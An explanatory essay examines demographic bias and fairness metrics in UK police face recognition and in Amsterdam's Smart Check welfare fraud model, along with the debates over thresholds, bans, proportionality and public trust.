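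British police mostly use face recognition to search a database for an unknown person's face. Software compares a picture of the person, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. Police make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software behind these searches and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and built a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database included a photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so anyone the software returned was a false match.

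The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and police can set a threshold below which it returns nobody. With no threshold, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results at two thresholds.

| Person searched for | False matches, threshold 0.8 | Right person found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |
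| White | 0.04% | 91% |

The figure for Black people combines very different rates for women and men. The software returned a false match in 9.9% of the searches for Black women and 0.4% of those for Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches for every group, but the software missed 13% of the Black people and 2% of the Asian people who were in the database.

The test is good evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence of its exact size. A rate of 0.04% in fewer than 3,914 searches amounts to about one false match, so one more or one fewer would greatly change the ratio between the rates for Black and White people. The 60 Black women appeared in about ten pictures each, so a few whom the software often confused with others could account for many of the errors.

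The Home Office accepted that, at the setting police used, the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". It bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The UK's data protection regulator said it was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

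Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that some forces successfully lobbied to use the faulty system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A stricter setting may be unpopular because it misses more people. In the laboratory's figures, the software found almost everyone who was in the database when no threshold was set, but missed about 8% of them at a threshold of 0.9. A detective loses a lead with each miss, but may expect a colleague to catch a false match later.

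### Unequal errors and unequal exposure

A false match in a database search harms someone whose custody photograph looks similar to the picture being searched, but does no direct harm to the unknown person in that picture. Only people the police have already photographed therefore run this risk.

Suppose a city has two groups of 10,000 people each. The police hold photographs of 2,000 people from the first group and 500 from the second, and each photographed person has a 1 in 500 chance every year of wrongly appearing as a possible suspect. The software is equally accurate for both groups, but on average four people from the first group and one from the second will wrongly come under suspicion each year, because the police have photographed four times as many people from the first.

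The National Physical Laboratory examined these two sources of inequality separately. It measured the algorithm's errors on a balanced database, and also considered how the mix of people the police search for affects who appears in the results. Better software can correct only the algorithm's errors. If police search more often for people from one group, or have arrested more of them without good reason, that inequality will remain.

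Live face recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a list of people the police want to find, so the location of the cameras largely determines whose faces are scanned. Ban the Scan, a coalition of 27 organisations in New York, argues that face recognition and similar technologies disproportionately target people of colour, Muslims, immigrants and LGBTQ people. A police force could respond by spreading its cameras evenly across the city, which might satisfy people who objected to being singled out but would give those who object to being scanned at all more reason to object.

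A trial on London's railways shows why error rates are not enough to judge whether police should use face recognition. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match. A single error is too few to compare error rates between groups. The trial would count as a success if false matches were the only concern, but police scanned half a million travellers' faces and the technology led directly to no arrests.

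### Measures that disagree about the same system

Even people who care only about errors have to choose how to compare them. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research in which the company Fime and academic partners studied what happens when fairness metrics disagree, and found that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition.

The British test shows how such a disagreement can arise. At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches, so an analyst who counted those would find no disparity. An analyst who counted missed matches at the same threshold would find that the software missed Black people more than six times as often as Asian people. At 0.8, White people had by far the fewest false matches, but at 0.9 the software missed Asian people less often than White people.

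Analysts can also disagree when they all count false matches. The following figures are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False matches, first group | 0.01% | 2% |
| False matches, second group | 0.5% | 4% |
| Ratio between the groups | 50 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Difference between the groups | 0.49 points | 2 points |

A regulator that limited the ratio to 3 to 1 would approve System B and reject System A, although both groups have fewer false matches under System A. A regulator that limited the difference to one percentage point would do the opposite. The ratio is also impossible to calculate if one group has no errors.

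Researchers have tried to combine false matches and missed matches into one number. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* describes two such formulas from NIST. One adds the worst ratios for each kind of error, and the other multiplies them. Both use weights, so somebody has to decide how bad a false match is compared with a missed one. Weights that suit unlocking a phone would be wrong for identifying a murder suspect. An international standard published in 2024 calls for reporting each group's error rates but does not prescribe a single measure of fairness.

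The choice of threshold can also make face recognition software look fairer than it is. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) criticises an older practice that does this by giving each group the threshold that works best for it, rather than using one threshold for everybody as the standard recommends. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) proposes an index of how far a set of metrics conflict on the same model. If the index were high, a police force would have reason not to rely on one favourable result, though the force would still have to decide which errors mattered most.

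The National Physical Laboratory's definition of an equitable system involves similar choices. A system can qualify if the differences between groups are statistically insignificant. But small tests often miss real differences, so a system could qualify because its testers used too few people. The laboratory chose a group of 401 partly to avoid this problem. A system can also qualify if its differences are "inconsequential" for the people affected. Deciding that takes a judgement about harm as well as a measurement.

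### Better software or a ban

Reformers want more accurate software because false matches can put innocent people in jail. According to Mills, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed two lawsuits in 2026, in Maryland and Florida, over arrests that followed incorrect matches. The British figures suggest that in 1,000 searches for Black people who were not in the database, the software would return a false match in about 55 at the lower threshold and in none, or very few, at the higher one. People who might be falsely matched have a strong interest in the higher threshold, whatever they think of face recognition.

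A false match usually leads to a wrongful arrest only if officers act on it without checking. British police treat a match as a lead, and a trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine it. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a Washington Post investigation which found that officers in the United States routinely ignored such rules and immediately arrested the most likely match. Better software would produce fewer false matches, and requiring independent evidence before an arrest would protect people from those that remained.

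In a 2017 essay, *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, Nabil Hassein opposed the reformers' aim, arguing that Black people have no reason to want software to recognise their faces more easily, because the police and other powerful institutions would use the improvement against them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital rights group that published Guariglia's article, reaches a similar conclusion about everybody and wants a ban on police use of face recognition "whether it is fully accurate or not".

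The EFF's position passes both the equality test and the accuracy test because it would still hold if the results were equal or perfect. Hassein's argument is partly about inequality in who controls the technology and whom they use it on. Equal error rates would not remove that inequality and could make it worse.

Both sides can be right about the effects of more accurate face recognition. Suppose new software finds 98% of the Black people in the database instead of 87%. This helps police find a murderer and protect the public, including Black people who might be the next victims, but it also helps them identify and intimidate people at a peaceful protest. The objection to using it on protesters is therefore a reason to limit how police use the software, and supports a complete ban only if such limits would not work.

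The main disagreement is over whether limits would work. Opponents can point to the American officers who ignored the rule about investigating first. British ministers think that legislation and inspection can control the police. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced plans for a watchdog that could go to court to stop a force from using the technology, and for required independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A new law would also require the police to use face recognition proportionately, and only where they believe wanted people could be present. The second condition could be a weak limit, depending on how courts interpret it, because someone the police want is nearly always present in the centre of a large city.

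The case for police face recognition rests on its results. Cameras that the Metropolitan Police piloted in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026 led to 173 arrests, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, and offences linked to violence against women and girls were down 21%. This comparison does not show how much of the fall the cameras caused, since crime may also have fallen in places without them. But many people would accept a quick scan in exchange for 173 arrests, especially if the alternative were more officers stopping people on a hunch.

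The Home Office also reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 of them for breaching orders or registration rules. If all the matches were correct, none of the other 79 stops counts as an error. Some people would call those stops sensible supervision, others would call them harassment of people who were obeying the law, and testing the system for bias cannot resolve that disagreement.

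The 2025 test showed that a widely used police system had large gaps in error rates between groups at a setting close to normal use, which gave the government a reason to replace the algorithm. The Home Office now describes the replacement as "highly accurate and without bias". If that is correct, people who objected only to the racial gap would have no remaining complaint about the algorithm, but the EFF would oppose it just as strongly.

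Members of the US Congress reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act on 25 September 2026, according to a news release from Senator Edward Markey that Targeted News Service carried. According to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026), the bill would ban federal agencies from using systems that identify people by their face, voice or gait, and only another act of Congress could lift the ban. States and cities would have to adopt similar bans to receive certain federal grants. Courts could not admit evidence collected in breach of the law, and people could sue over unlawful use of their data. The bill has not become law. The Office of Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (2023) announced an earlier version.

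The bill's sponsors object to both errors and surveillance. They say that Black, Brown and Asian people may be up to 100 times as likely as White men to be misidentified, and that immigration agencies use the technology to track and intimidate people. The figure of 100 matches the upper end of the range NIST reported in 2019, but the gap varied widely between algorithms, so a supplier with a much smaller gap could fairly say that the figure does not describe its product. The complaint about intimidation would still apply to that product. The bill makes no exception for accurate systems, which fits the objection to surveillance much better than the objection to errors.

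### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system for checking welfare applications is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists its code and ran tests for them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story through the people involved.

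Amsterdam officials began designing the system, called Smart Check, in 2019, and wanted to show that they could do better than the national government. That year the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. It had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021.

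A caseworker checked every welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was supposed to take over the first check, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Internal documents predicted that it would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from having to repay money they should never have received.

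The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and the designers tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. The city investigated applicants whose risk score from the model was above 0.56. The designers chose a type of model that let officials see which facts had raised a score.

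The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, which created two problems. If investigators had been too suspicious of some groups, the model could reproduce that bias, and the city admitted that deciding which cases deserved investigation was partly subjective. Also, more than half of the cases in the data were labelled as deserving investigation, whereas caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7% of people.

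### Four answers about the first model

Lighthouse Reports calculated several fairness measures for the original model. The model flagged a much larger share of applicants without Dutch nationality than of Dutch nationals, but some of the other comparisons were less clear.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
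| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The figures imply that city staff judged 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants to deserve investigation. With such different base rates, an imperfect model could not treat both groups equally on every measure.

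Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that needless investigation was the main harm, so each group should bear it equally. This choice is defensible, but it understates the gap faced by applicants who have done nothing wrong. Non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged by the city's measure, but 1.7 times as likely when counting only applicants who needed no investigation.

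The city then ran the model on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators checked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. Wrongful flags were 30% more common for people without Dutch citizenship and nearly twice as common for people of non-Western nationality. They were also 14% more common for men than for women.

Amsterdam also checked its own caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before replacing staff with software. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The comparison gave the city a realistic standard for its model, although the city itself had judged which flags were wrong.

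To correct the model, the designers changed how much each past case counted in its training. They gave cases that deserved investigation less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one, and did the reverse for cases that did not. This made errors by non-Western applicants rarer in the weighted data than in the records, so the model became less likely to flag them.

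On the old applications, this *reweighting* almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, as well as the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it writes that reducing one bias will always increase another. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, although reweighting alone gives a model no new information about applicants.

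### The live pilot

The city's tests suggested that the new version was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the spring of 2023, Amsterdam described its plans in a public register of government algorithms. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* says the model would treat groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that people would review its recommendations before any decision.

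The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications that year. It increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The bias also reversed, so that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. The model was trained on data in which over half of the cases deserved investigation, so it overestimated the risk for ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold could have prevented the extra investigations, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction.

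Chance may explain part of the gap. Suppose the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 160 of the women and 131 of the men. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but if the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. The real numbers may have been stronger or weaker evidence of a difference. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and he wanted about another year of tests.

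In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

Amsterdam therefore dropped Smart Check over its disparity figures. Those figures did not show that applicants were better off without it, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The model replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision. Amsterdam promised a report on bias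 among its caseworkers but postponed it several times.

### Whether a fair version would have been proportionate

Some critics had rejected Smart Check before anyone knew about its biases. The city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 people that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, from the autumn of 2021. The council persuaded officials to use fewer facts about applicants and to exclude age. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

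Amsterdam used proportionality to support the opposite conclusion. In its register entry, the city wrote that a more accurate model would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations and would therefore be more proportionate. The city was comparing the software with its caseworkers, while the council was asking whether the fraud problem justified such a system.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for welfare. Caseworkers flag 70 of them, and investigators find nothing wrong in 35 of those cases. Software that flagged the same number with the same accuracy, but spread the 35 mistakes evenly across groups, would be fair by the city's measure. It would change who was wrongly flagged, but investigators would still examine the bank statements of 35 people who had done nothing wrong.

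If the software could find the same 35 problems with only 10 mistakes, it would spare 25 people an investigation. That would be a strong argument for using it. The benefits official Harry Bodaar hoped for a similar result when he said the city wanted to check only people who needed checking. The pilot showed no such gain. Even a fair version of Smart Check would have been hard to justify if it performed the same way, because it would have subjected every applicant to a risk score without reducing investigations or finding errors more reliably.

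The council's 3% figure is less decisive than it seems, because caseworkers also checked every application and faced the same low rate of fraud. The model also looked for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. Still, the low rate is a good reason to ask whether the city should put its effort into screening applicants for fraud at all. Council members wanted more attention to rising living costs and burdensome paperwork, and they considered the existing checks discriminatory too.

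Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, called the project "fundamentally a bad idea". He questioned whether a government may use past behaviour to judge what citizens will do. That concern fits a tool like COMPAS better than Smart Check, which estimated whether a submitted application contained errors. A perfect version of Smart Check would have flagged only applications that contained errors. De Zwart's broader objection to profiling people in a weak position still applies, since applicants cannot easily refuse to be scored by the office that pays their rent.

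He suggested that the city could instead look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not claimed it. That system might use similar data and make similar mistakes, but a false positive would lead to an unnecessary letter about benefits, which is much less harmful than a home visit from an investigator. Anyone who objects to profiling itself would have to oppose this system too, but someone who objects to the suspicion and its consequences could support it.

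Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, worried that the many checks on Smart Check had hidden the political questions. Councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, after years of work. She wanted them to debate what kind of profiling the city considers justified, "something you cannot put into a checkbox". Because the project ended over its biases, they could stop it without that debate. Bodaar says Amsterdam will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, but the disparity figures are no reason to reject a future system that passes the tests Smart Check failed.

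### What benefit recipients think

Surveys offer some evidence about whether the Participation Council's distrust was unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting longer, for example eight weeks, for a human to decide a benefit claim and getting a faster decision from an AI system that was 5% to 30% more likely to reject a valid claim.

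Many people accepted a few more mistakes in return for speed, but benefit recipients were significantly less willing to do so than others. A wrongful rejection is much more serious for someone who depends on the money, so this difference does not mean that recipients misunderstood the technology. In the British survey, however, many participants preferred human caseworkers even if the AI system was just as fast and accurate. Telling people that they could appeal to a human increased their trust only slightly.

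The surveys asked about hypothetical decisions on claims, so they are an imperfect guide to opinions about fraud detection in Amsterdam. Distrust also doesn't prove that a use is wrong, since people can distrust a system that would treat them better than a human would. But distrust matters for legitimacy, particularly when people cannot take their claim elsewhere. Participants who resented the use of AI in welfare decisions also tended to trust the government less.

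People who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients were better at judging what non-recipients thought. A government that relies on the average voter's opinion, or on officials' guesses about claimants, can therefore misjudge what claimants will accept without meaning to ignore them. Amsterdam did consult its claimants' representatives, but it went ahead with the pilot after they told it to stop.
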